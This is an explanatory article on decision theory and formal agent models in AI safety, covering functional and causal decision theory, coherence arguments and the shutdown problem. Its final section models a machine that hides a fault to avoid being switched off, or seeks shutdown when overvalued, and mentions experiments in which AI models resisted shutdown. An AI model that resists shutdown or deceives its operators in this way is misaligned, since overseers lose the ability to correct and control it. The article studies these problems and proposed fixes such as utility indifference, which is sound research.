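# Decision theory and formal models of agency in reasoning about advanced AI

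## What a formal model of an agent is and why it was applied to AI

Decision theory is the mathematical study of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. Decision theorists call the chooser an "agent", which can be anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a company or a computer program. Philosophers, economists and statisticians developed the theory mostly with human choosers in mind. Since about 2009, researchers around Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, have used it to study how a very capable AI system should choose and how it would actually choose. Academic philosophers and computer scientists work on related questions, and many reject MIRI's answers.

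In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein justify this abstract approach by arguing that a powerful AI system may meet situations its makers never imagined, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about what it will do later. They cite an experiment, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds designs by repeated variation and selection) was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. It would have produced one on a simulated circuit board, but on real hardware it turned the circuit tracks of its motherboard into a makeshift radio, which amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that explains why a given way of making decisions should keep working outside the test.

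### The parts of the model

A formal model of an agent specifies the actions the agent can take and the observations it might make. It assigns each possible outcome a probability, which measures how strongly the agent expects it, and a utility, which measures how much the agent values it. Utility can reflect money, safety, other people's welfare or anything else, so the model does not require the agent to be selfish. The model also includes a rule for choosing an action based on this information.

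The usual rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility: the sum, over possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it in a form that rival theories can share. In slightly simplified notation:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a; x) · U(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, x is everything the agent has observed so far, and U(o) is the utility of o. P(o if a; x) is the probability that o would occur if the agent, having observed x, did a.

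Suppose a delivery robot can take a parcel across a river by bridge or by tunnel. The bridge is closed one day in five, and the robot finds out only on arrival. If it takes the bridge, the parcel arrives early (utility 10) when the bridge is open and late (utility 2) when it is closed. The tunnel is slower but always open, so the parcel arrives on time (utility 7). The bridge has expected utility 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and the tunnel has 7. A robot that maximizes expected utility therefore takes the bridge, although the tunnel would be better one day in five.

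Suppose the robot now learns by radio, before it leaves, whether the bridge is open. It can then choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make. With two possible messages and two routes, there are four possible policies.

| If the message is "open" | If the message is "closed" | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bridge | bridge | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 |
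| tunnel | tunnel | 7 |
| bridge | tunnel | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4 |
| tunnel | bridge | 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 2 = 6 |

A robot that waited for the message before comparing the routes would behave exactly as the best policy prescribes. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the two methods often agree. They can prescribe different actions when somebody else acts on a forecast of how the agent would respond to an observation.

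### What "if I did this" means

The robot's calculation implicitly assumes that the bridge is open with probability 0.8 whichever route the robot picks, so the result doesn't depend on how we interpret "if the robot took the bridge". In other problems, most of the disagreement is about how to interpret statements of this kind.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rational agent who can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learned that she picked up the $1, we would guess that she had a good reason; perhaps a strange man nearby was buying $1 bills for $1,000. Suppose, to invent a figure, that such a buyer is present nine out of ten times when she takes the $1. Then, given that she takes it, the $1 bill is worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1 = $900.10 on average. But taking the bill doesn't cause a buyer to appear. If she took it without a reason, she would end up with $99 less than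 if she had taken the $100.

In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" means "given that". EDT ranks actions by how good the news of having taken them would be, using the ordinary conditional probability of each outcome given the action and the observations. The bill example alone doesn't refute EDT, because an evidential theorist can reply that the agent should condition on everything she knows, including that she has looked around and seen no buyer. Doing so removes the $900 from the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with a general version of this defence, in which enough self-knowledge removes most of the misleading correlations. They think the defence fails in the cases that matter to the dispute.

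Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks actions by what they would cause. One way to make this exact is to use Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. The modeller cuts the arrows leading into the node for the agent's action, sets that node to the action being considered, and works out the effects. In the banknote case, the cut removes the link between the buyer's presence and the agent's choice, so taking the $1 has no effect on whether a buyer is there.

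Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal, treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function. It ranks the possible outputs by imagining the function returning each one and counting everything that would change as a result. This includes the behaviour of a second machine that runs the same function, or of a forecaster with an accurate model of it.

All three theories recommend the same action when an action is correlated only with the things it causes, as in the delivery robot's case. They disagree about Newcomblike problems, in which something in the world predicts, copies or resembles the agent's choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has already either put money in a box or left it empty, based on a forecast of what the agent will take.

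So the instruction to maximise expected utility doesn't by itself single out an action. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that two agents with the same preferences and the same beliefs about the facts can choose differently because they construct their "what if" scenarios differently. They add that no satisfactory general theory of such scenarios existed when they wrote. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, and it is hard to say what the world would be like if it took a different one.

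### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

In the delivery robot example, someone outside the problem had already listed the robot's possible actions and treated the robot as separate from the river. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to show how much that separation contributes.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may not know which game it is, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any input. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The expected utility formula fits his situation exactly. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and their technical example is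 AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment and is itself uncomputable.

Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy an embedded agent because she is part of the world she reasons about and acts on, and smaller than it. This causes problems for almost every term of the formula. She has no well-defined input and output channels, so there is no function from her actions to results, and her own choice is one more fact about the environment. Because she is smaller than her world, she can't store even one exact hypothesis about it, whereas ordinary probabilistic reasoning starts with many complete hypotheses. She can reason about herself and improve herself, which raises the question of whether an improved Emmy would keep the original's goals. And because she is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, those parts can change or work against the whole.

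These difficulties overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy has room for copies of her, and if copies exist, it is not obvious which outputs are hers.

People are embedded too, and economists have made a lot of progress with models that ignore this. Demski and Garrabrant answer that the separation between agent and world is an approximation that is especially likely to fail as AI systems become smarter. They don't defend this at length, and they say they are leaving aside the long arguments over which conceptual insights AI research needs.

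### What is different about software

A better reason to single out AI is that AI systems are programs. Anyone with a program's file can copy it, rerun it on the same input, read its code, predict its output by simulating it, and rewrite it. Nobody can do these things to a human brain with any precision.

Each of these facts complicates the simple model. When several copies run at once, one decision procedure produces actions in several places. A tester who runs the program in advance can act on the result before the program makes its "real" decision. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) starts from the possibility that one software system can read another's source code, and notes that institutions can already do something similar, since one company can read another's bylaws. An agent that can rewrite itself has to choose a decision procedure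 as well as an action.

The predictions don't have to be perfect for a situation to be Newcomblike. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI system whose programmers know its inner workings well enough to tell with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that humans also meet such situations regularly, for instance when they make contracts or resist threats, so software differs from humans only in degree here. They expect AI systems to meet such situations often, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict.

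*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) built its theory around this kind of agent from the start. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, with access to its own source code S and a string X that contains all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must pick an output string Y. Running S doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

### What the models are for

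Researchers put these models to three uses, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

The most ambitious use of a formal model is to prescribe how an AI system should choose. Soares and Fallenstein want a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent within it and a set of preferences, and returns the best action available. No computer could run it, but they want it as a standard for judging the shortcuts that real systems take. They think that someone who can't define the best decision in theory is probably not ready to build a shortcut to it. That is doubtful as a general claim about engineering, because evolution produced human brains by brute-force search without any such theory, as Demski and Garrabrant concede in a footnote. Demski and Garrabrant would like developers to be able to have confidence in a system without relying heavily on trial and error.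 Soares and Fallenstein also consider leaving the problem to the AI, which could work out what decision theory humans would have wanted. They object that humans would still have to trust the AI's way of deciding enough to give it that job.

Other researchers use the models to predict what an AI will do. Soares and Fallenstein consider an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and is about to play a single round of a game against an exact copy of itself. Each copy scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the agent cannot rewrite itself, it will defect and score 1. If it can rewrite itself before the copying happens, its best choice under CDT is to become an agent that cooperates, and so to stop following CDT. The reasoning is sound for the agent as described, but that agent has complete knowledge of its world and evaluates every possible action, which Soares and Fallenstein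 acknowledge is impractical. Applying the result to a real machine requires assuming that the machine comes close to CDT in the unusual situations where the theories disagree. Whether this holds for AI systems that are trained rather than written by hand is still in dispute.

Demski and Garrabrant have a third purpose, which is to expose gaps in the theory of choice. They use the example of a formal agent that chooses $5 over $10 to show that nobody can say precisely what it means to weigh up an action, even when everything about the world is known. They don't expect future machines to make this particular mistake. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an algorithm too slow to run in order to understand something that also matters for faster ones. This use of formal models assumes the least about real AI systems, but it also gives the least direct guidance about them. They say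 that in most cases they don't connect a research problem directly to a particular way an AI might fail.

### How the work developed

The philosophical argument is much older than its application to AI. Nozick (1969) introduced the predictor puzzle to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend of his and its inventor, the physicist William Newcomb. He presented it as a conflict between maximising expected utility and never taking an option that does worse than another in every possible state of the world. The dispute that followed split decision theorists into evidential and causal camps, and by 2015 Soares and Fallenstein described causal decision theory (CDT) as the academic standard.

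Dai posted his proposal on the discussion site LessWrong on 13 August 2009, partly because he saw little hope that Yudkowsky would soon publish a theory that Yudkowsky had been mentioning there. Dai's idea, which readers came to call updateless decision theory (UDT), is to follow the policy that looked best before any observation was made. He identified two large open problems: how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Within a week, Yudkowsky replied with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a summary of his own approach. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, published his full account, *Timeless Decision Theory*, in 2010. Timeless decision theory represents the decision as the output of an abstract computation that may run in more than one place. Yudkowsky and Soares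 presented FDT in 2017. Demski and Garrabrant's survey, which appeared online in November 2018 and as a paper in 2019, covered the choice problem alongside the other difficulties of embedded agents.

Researchers outside MIRI explored similar ideas. Yudkowsky and Soares list David Gauthier (1994), Gary Drescher (2006), Christopher Meacham (2010) and Wolfgang Spohn (2012) among them, and Soares and Fallenstein say that Spohn arrived independently at one of the two main ideas behind UDT. At Oxford, Stuart Armstrong studied anthropic problems, in which an agent has to reason from the fact of its own existence or position. A few principles settle many of these problems when the agents are identical, but that approach fails when they differ, so he proposed "anthropic decision theory", which generalises it to cover both cases. He claimed only that following it allows certain gains, not that it was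 the ideal decision theory. The ideas have also drawn outside criticism. *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) defends taking both boxes in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see the money, even though those who take only one usually end up richer.

Computer scientists are more interested in how several AI systems will deal with each other. Critch and colleagues wrote their 2022 paper at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. At Carnegie Mellon University, Conitzer and Oesterheld proposed a research programme in game theory for highly capable AI agents in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), on the grounds that such agents differ in some ways from the players game theorists traditionally study. In a talk that December, Conitzer described his laboratory's main concern as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", in which each program pursues its own goal and all of them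 end up worse off.

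## Whether an advanced AI must maximise expected utility

The rival theories of choice differ over what "if I did this" means, but they all have the agent maximise expected utility. An AI system might choose in some other way. The best-known argument that an advanced system would maximise expected utility is a coherence argument, on which any agent that does not act as if it is maximising expected utility must accept avoidable losses. If this argument succeeded, we could use it to make predictions about machines that nobody has built yet. In its simple form it fails, but the weaker claim that development pushes AI systems towards maximising expected utility is harder to dismiss.

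### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the central theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X, prefers Y, or is indifferent between them.
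- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to a certain Y, provided the chance of X is high enough. It also prefers a certain Y to some other gamble between them, in which the chance of Z is high enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, then it prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same holds for any probability strictly between 0 and 1.

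An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility.

An agent's utilities come from its own choices. We can give its best outcome, A, a utility of 1 and its worst, C, a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a 70 per cent chance of A (with C otherwise), then B has a utility of 0.7. A coin toss between B and C then has an expected utility of 0.35, so the agent must prefer a 40 per cent chance of A (with C otherwise) to that coin toss. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, would leave all these choices unchanged.

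The theorem doesn't require the agent to contain a utility function or calculate anything. It also leaves open what the agent values, and it doesn't show that any agent will satisfy the axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley stresses this last point in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023), where he observes that nothing in the theorem concerns losses or exploitation.

### Money pumps

To get from the theorem to a prediction about AI, someone has to show that breaking an axiom harms the agent. The usual way is to construct a money pump, a series of trades that the agent willingly makes but that leaves it worse off than if it had made none.

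Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any option for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader a dollar to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent now has A again and is three dollars poorer. It would have done better to refuse every trade, and any consistent ranking of the three options would have prevented this loss.

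The AI researcher Steve Omohundro brought this kind of reasoning into discussions of AI with two papers in 2007 and 2008. His example was an agent that takes taxis in a circle between three cities, which Yudkowsky retells in *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent* (2015), an article for the reference site Arbital. At $50 a ride, the agent spends $150 on three rides and ends up back in Berkeley.

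Circular preferences violate transitivity. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities*, uses the Allais paradox to build a subtler money pump for violations of independence. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v, the first preference requires 1 > 0.9v. The second requires 0.45v > 0.5, or equivalently 0.9v > 1, so no value of v satisfies both.

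Suppose someone with both preferences has a switch set to A, and a fair coin is about to be tossed. If it lands heads, she gets nothing. If it lands tails, she gets $1 million with the switch at A, or a 90 per cent chance of $5 million with it at B. Before the toss, A gives her a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and B a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, she is then choosing between a certain $1 million and a gamble, so she pays another penny to move it back to A. Leaving the switch alone would have saved her a penny if the coin landed heads and two if it landed tails.

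An agent that foresaw the second payment would have a reason to refuse the first. So philosophers who make careful use of money pumps assume that the agent knows every trade it will be offered, and try to show that it loses anyway.

### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

In a 2007 paper that Thornley quotes, Omohundro promised a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". It would show that an agent that wastes nothing must maximise expected utility.

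Yudkowsky's 2017 essay makes a similar case through trade-offs. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No fixed rate of exchange between apples and oranges is consistent with all her trades. Yudkowsky argues that whenever no set of relative values fits an agent's trades, some other set of trades would have got it more of one thing it wants and no less of anything else. In a footnote, he calls his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, rather than proofs.

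Yudkowsky's Arbital article explains why this should apply to AI. Incoherent choices lead to losses like the $150 in taxi fares. Programmers who notice such losses will want to remove them, training will tend to penalise them, and a self-modifying AI may remove them itself. An incoherence simple enough for a human to predict should also be easy for a powerful AI to find and fix. Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't expect to identify, before it happens, a specific incoherence in such a system that would cause serious losses.

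That is a claim about how the AI will look to humans, and Yudkowsky qualifies it heavily. He accepts that perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. An incoherence that doesn't disadvantage the agent may survive, because there is no pressure to remove it. The argument may not apply to some designs, such as a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms with huge amounts of computation and can't modify itself. There may also be something better than probability theory and expected utility that nobody has discovered. He therefore warns developers against a safety plan that would fail catastrophically if the AI turned out not to be coherent.

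People often repeat the argument without these qualifications. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, sets out the simple version so that he can test each step. In slightly simplified form, the argument that Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines runs as follows:

1. An agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
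2. AI systems at least as cognitively capable as humans will not accept such trades.
3. So these systems will satisfy the axioms and, by the theorem, behave as if maximising expected utility.
4. Knowing this will help us predict what they do.

Bales rejects the claims about guaranteed losses, about avoiding them and about prediction, but thinks a more modest claim could replace each one.

### The gap in the theorems

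The claim about guaranteed losses fails most clearly for the continuity axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather have B for certain than take any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. This needn't be foolish if C is terrible enough. Let A− be the same as A but with the agent a penny poorer, and suppose the agent still prefers A− to B. It will then pay the penny to avoid any risk of C, even one in a billion. For tiny risks the benefit is almost nothing, but the agent still gets something for its penny, so the loss isn't guaranteed. Bales finds no better money pump in the literature.

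Bales doubts that capable AI systems would avoid even this weaker kind of trap. An AI that gave infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed price to reduce any chance of it. A swindler who promised infinite value for £100 might still fail, because the AI would ask whether £100 could do more good elsewhere. A formal model of the agent can do without continuity, but a model with fewer axioms may reveal less about behaviour. He is more sympathetic to keeping continuity as an openly declared simplification.

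Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems they cite and found that none shows this.

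| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences that meet certain axioms fit some probabilities and utilities | No link to losses |
| Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | A similar result from different axioms | No link to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose the agent to bets it is sure to lose | No constraint on preferences |
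| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain axioms behave like probabilities | No link to losses or preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Completeness and transitivity are assumed |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In Yudkowsky's example, someone gives heads a probability of 0.6 and tails a probability of 0.7. She will trade an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because she values the promise at 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 apples. The example is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it doesn't show that she must be able to rank any two things she might want.

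The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest to what the argument needs, and Yudkowsky names it as the real argument for expected utility. But it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley similarly objects that Omohundro's derivation overlooks completeness and continuity.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Thornley with a small theorem about an agent described by how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no cycle of moves extracts money from the agent, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that expected utility requires more than the absence of circular preferences. Shah had already noted that the theorem assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every move. They ended up agreeing about the mathematics but not about whether earlier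 writers had made an error or had merely left an assumption unstated, as people often do when they put a theorem into ordinary English.

### Incomplete preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, so the fact that it will pick one when it has to choose doesn't show that its preferences are complete. Small improvements distinguish the two ways of lacking a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it has an extra dollar in it. Someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. Her preferences are incomplete, because she doesn't rank the egg against the album, even as equally good.

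Such preferences seem open to a money pump of their own. The agent prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but ranks neither against the album. Suppose it starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers to swap them for the album, and the agent has no preference against the swap, so it may agree. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may agree. It now has the egg but has lost the dollar.

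But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both trades. Thornley proposes what he calls the Caprice Rule, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent may keep B but may not trade it for A. The rule blocks every money pump of this kind.

The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent act against its preferences. Thornley argues that it never does, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can look ahead. Suppose the agent has turned down A+ and must now choose between X and Y. If X is worse than A+, the rule excludes it, leaving Y. Taking Y would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred X to Y. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than A+, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned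 down A+.

A defender of completeness can reply that an agent following the rule behaves as if its preferences were complete. Once it has turned down A+ for B, it refuses to swap B for A, just as it would if it preferred B to A. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this. But the agent's apparent ranking depends on the order of the offers. If it had first turned down a slightly improved version of B for A, it would later refuse to swap A for B. An observer would therefore need to know which offers the agent had already received to predict which ranking it would appear to follow.

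The dispute over completeness matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

### Whether an agent would complete its preferences

John Wentworth once held that agents with incomplete preferences need not lose anything. He later changed his mind, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and have a few chances to exchange it for a randomly chosen one. They make the exchange only if both prefer the new pizza.

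| Topping | Utility to John | Utility to David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom but rank neither against anchovy. Unranked toppings can't be treated as equally good, because pepperoni and mushroom would then both be as good as anchovy, and therefore as good as each other. John vetoes a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a move from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom.

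Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which each gives up one veto. John would stop vetoing moves from mushroom to anchovy, which gain David 2 and cost John 1. David would stop vetoing moves from anchovy to pepperoni, which gain John 2 and cost David 1. If each move happens once, both men are better off by 1. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can use a lottery to decide who gives up his veto, and set the odds so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. Overall, the only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. When both give up their vetoes, the pair has a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. Wentworth and Lorell think a single agent with incomplete preferences is in the same position, and would commit or modify itself in the same way.

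Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several difficulties. John and David may disagree about which offers are likely, and then no lottery may suit both. A pizza may also be worth having only because someone else will trade a better one for it. In the basic model, John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that something else might do the planning, such as a human designer or the training process that shapes an AI's preferences.

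In the discussion beneath *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley argues that an agent can avoid dominated strategies by following the Caprice Rule if it can see the available sequences of trades, and that if it can't see them, it doesn't know what it missed, so missing it gives the agent no reason to change its preferences. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), a set of theorems written in response to the dispute, also claims that incomplete preferences don't force an agent into strictly dominated strategies.

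The pizza example seems to depend on how the pair trades as well as on what it prefers. John and David refuse every exchange between unranked toppings. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could accept anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy, ending up with a topping it prefers to mushroom. If it were never offered pepperoni, it would be left with anchovy, which it doesn't regard as worse than mushroom. So incomplete preferences alone don't guarantee a loss. Training might still fill the gaps for other reasons, but that depends on the training method, and a designer who wanted to keep the gaps could work against it.

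### Whether a capable AI would avoid every pump

Even if every violation of the axioms did expose an agent to a sure loss, a capable AI might leave some of these vulnerabilities unfixed, as Bales points out that successful institutions do. Suppose three directors on a company's board rank three plans: Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Company boards use majority voting despite fierce competition, presumably because exploitation is rare in practice or because voting has other advantages.

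Making an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms protects it from exploitation less than it seems to. A money pump is only dangerous if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Anyone that determined could also try fraud or extortion, which work even on agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms.

Making an AI coherent also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at something else, such as understanding the stock market. Checking every choice against a detailed model of the world takes more computation than any machine will have, although a coarser model or an approximation is feasible. And an AI that builds its own successor may not want the successor to be coherent. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C instead,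 it will pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the first AI's preferences.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation probably outweigh the benefits. His evidence from boardrooms is suggestive at most, since few people are in a position to offer a board one trade after another. Software is easier to probe, and Bales notes that an adversary with an AI's source code might find the AI easier to exploit. He accepts that development will push AI systems towards coherence, especially in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. This is close to what Yudkowsky's Arbital article claims once its qualifications are included, but much weaker than the claim that an advanced AI must maximise expected utility.

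### The objection that any behaviour fits some utility function

Shah has argued that even if an AI does act as if maximising expected utility, we can't infer anything from that alone about what it will do. Bales illustrates the problem with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to swap the carrot for an apple. Although this looks like a money pump, the agent's preferences are consistent if it values a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. We can represent any behaviour as maximising expected utility in the same way, by assigning a positive utility to each thing the agent actually does and zero to everything else.

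An agent that pays to end up where it started hasn't always been tricked. In *Coherence Arguments Imply a Force for Goal-Directed Behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts compares such an agent to someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back where she began with less money, but she doesn't mind, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, an agent that twitches at random might care about the exact sequence of its twitches.

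The objection also applies to money pump arguments. A circular series of trades is a loss only if the agent cares about what it holds at the end and not about how it got there. These arguments therefore depend on a prior assumption about what the agent values.

Defenders can make that assumption explicit. Yudkowsky takes for granted in his fruit example that Alice wants more of each fruit. Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers only values that depend on the state of the world at some final time. With a restriction like this, coherence rules out some behaviour. Suppose an agent can reach either final state P or final state Q from each of two starting points, and it goes to P from one and to Q from the other. If only the final state matters, the agent must either be indifferent between P and Q or have made a mistake, because no utility function that ranks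 one above the other fits both choices.

Grace grants that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that consistently makes some favoured outcomes more likely, but thinks there is still pressure towards it. A later AI Impacts page, *What Do Coherence Arguments Imply about the Behavior of Advanced AI?* (2021), agrees that AI systems that become more coherent will probably also come to look more goal-directed. This is a hypothesis about how AI systems develop, not a consequence of the theorem. Shah thinks there are plausible reasons to expect goal-directed AI, but that they don't come from coherence arguments.

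Bales would restrict the utility functions by studying current training methods, or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. The AI's probabilities need limits too, since strange enough beliefs can also rationalise any behaviour. But Bales suggests that once we know what an AI is likely to want, that knowledge may be more useful than the axioms for predicting what it will do. If an AI wants to win as many games of chess as possible, with no limit on where or when, there is reason to expect it to seek resources and try to survive. There is no such reason if we know only that its preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and independent.

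## Whether an agent would let itself be switched off

An AI that is trying to win as many games of chess as possible has a reason to keep running, even without a survival instinct, because it can't win any games after someone turns it off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people press its off button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

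Suppose a machine values its work at 10 if it keeps running and at 0 if its operators press the off button, which it expects them to do with probability 0.5. If it doesn't interfere, its expected utility is 5. It can cut the chance of a press to 0.1, perhaps by hiding a fault, but doing so lowers its utility by 1. Its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, so it hides the fault.

The operators could try making shutdown more attractive. If the machine values shutdown at 20, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. Raising the chance of a press to 0.9, at a loss of 1, is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 18, so the machine now tries to get itself turned off. With these numbers, it leaves the button alone only if it values shutdown at between 7.5 and 12.5. The less the machine loses by interfering, the narrower this range is.

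In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved that a shutdown payoff can be too low or too high in this way. Setting it too high may be more dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or helps with its creators' attempts to correct it. At a minimum, it must let its creators change it or turn it off, must not deceive or manipulate them, should repair broken safety measures or report them, and must preserve all this in any new agents it builds. The off button is a toy version of the larger problem, and Soares and colleagues don't expect anyone to use their model as the basis for fitting one to a real agent. *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice* cites several experiments from 2024 and 2025 in which leading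 AI models resisted shutdown in artificial settings, which is some evidence that the behaviour isn't only theoretical.

### Utility indifference

One solution is to make the agent value being switched off and staying on equally. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very intelligent AI would take control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to being destroyed.

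Soares and colleagues formalise a version of this idea. The agent takes an action a, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and then takes a final action. It has a normal utility function U_N, which its programmers don't fully trust, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. If nobody presses the button, it receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S plus a compensating term:

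f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a]

The first part of the term gives the agent what it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button. The second part subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. For the machine, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 whether or not anyone presses it. Hiding the fault is worth 9 either way, because the machine still loses 1 by hiding it, so it leaves the button alone. A fixed bonus of 10 would work only until the machine's prospects changed. If it won a lottery, normal operation would again be worth more than shutdown, so the term has to change with everything the agent does and observes.

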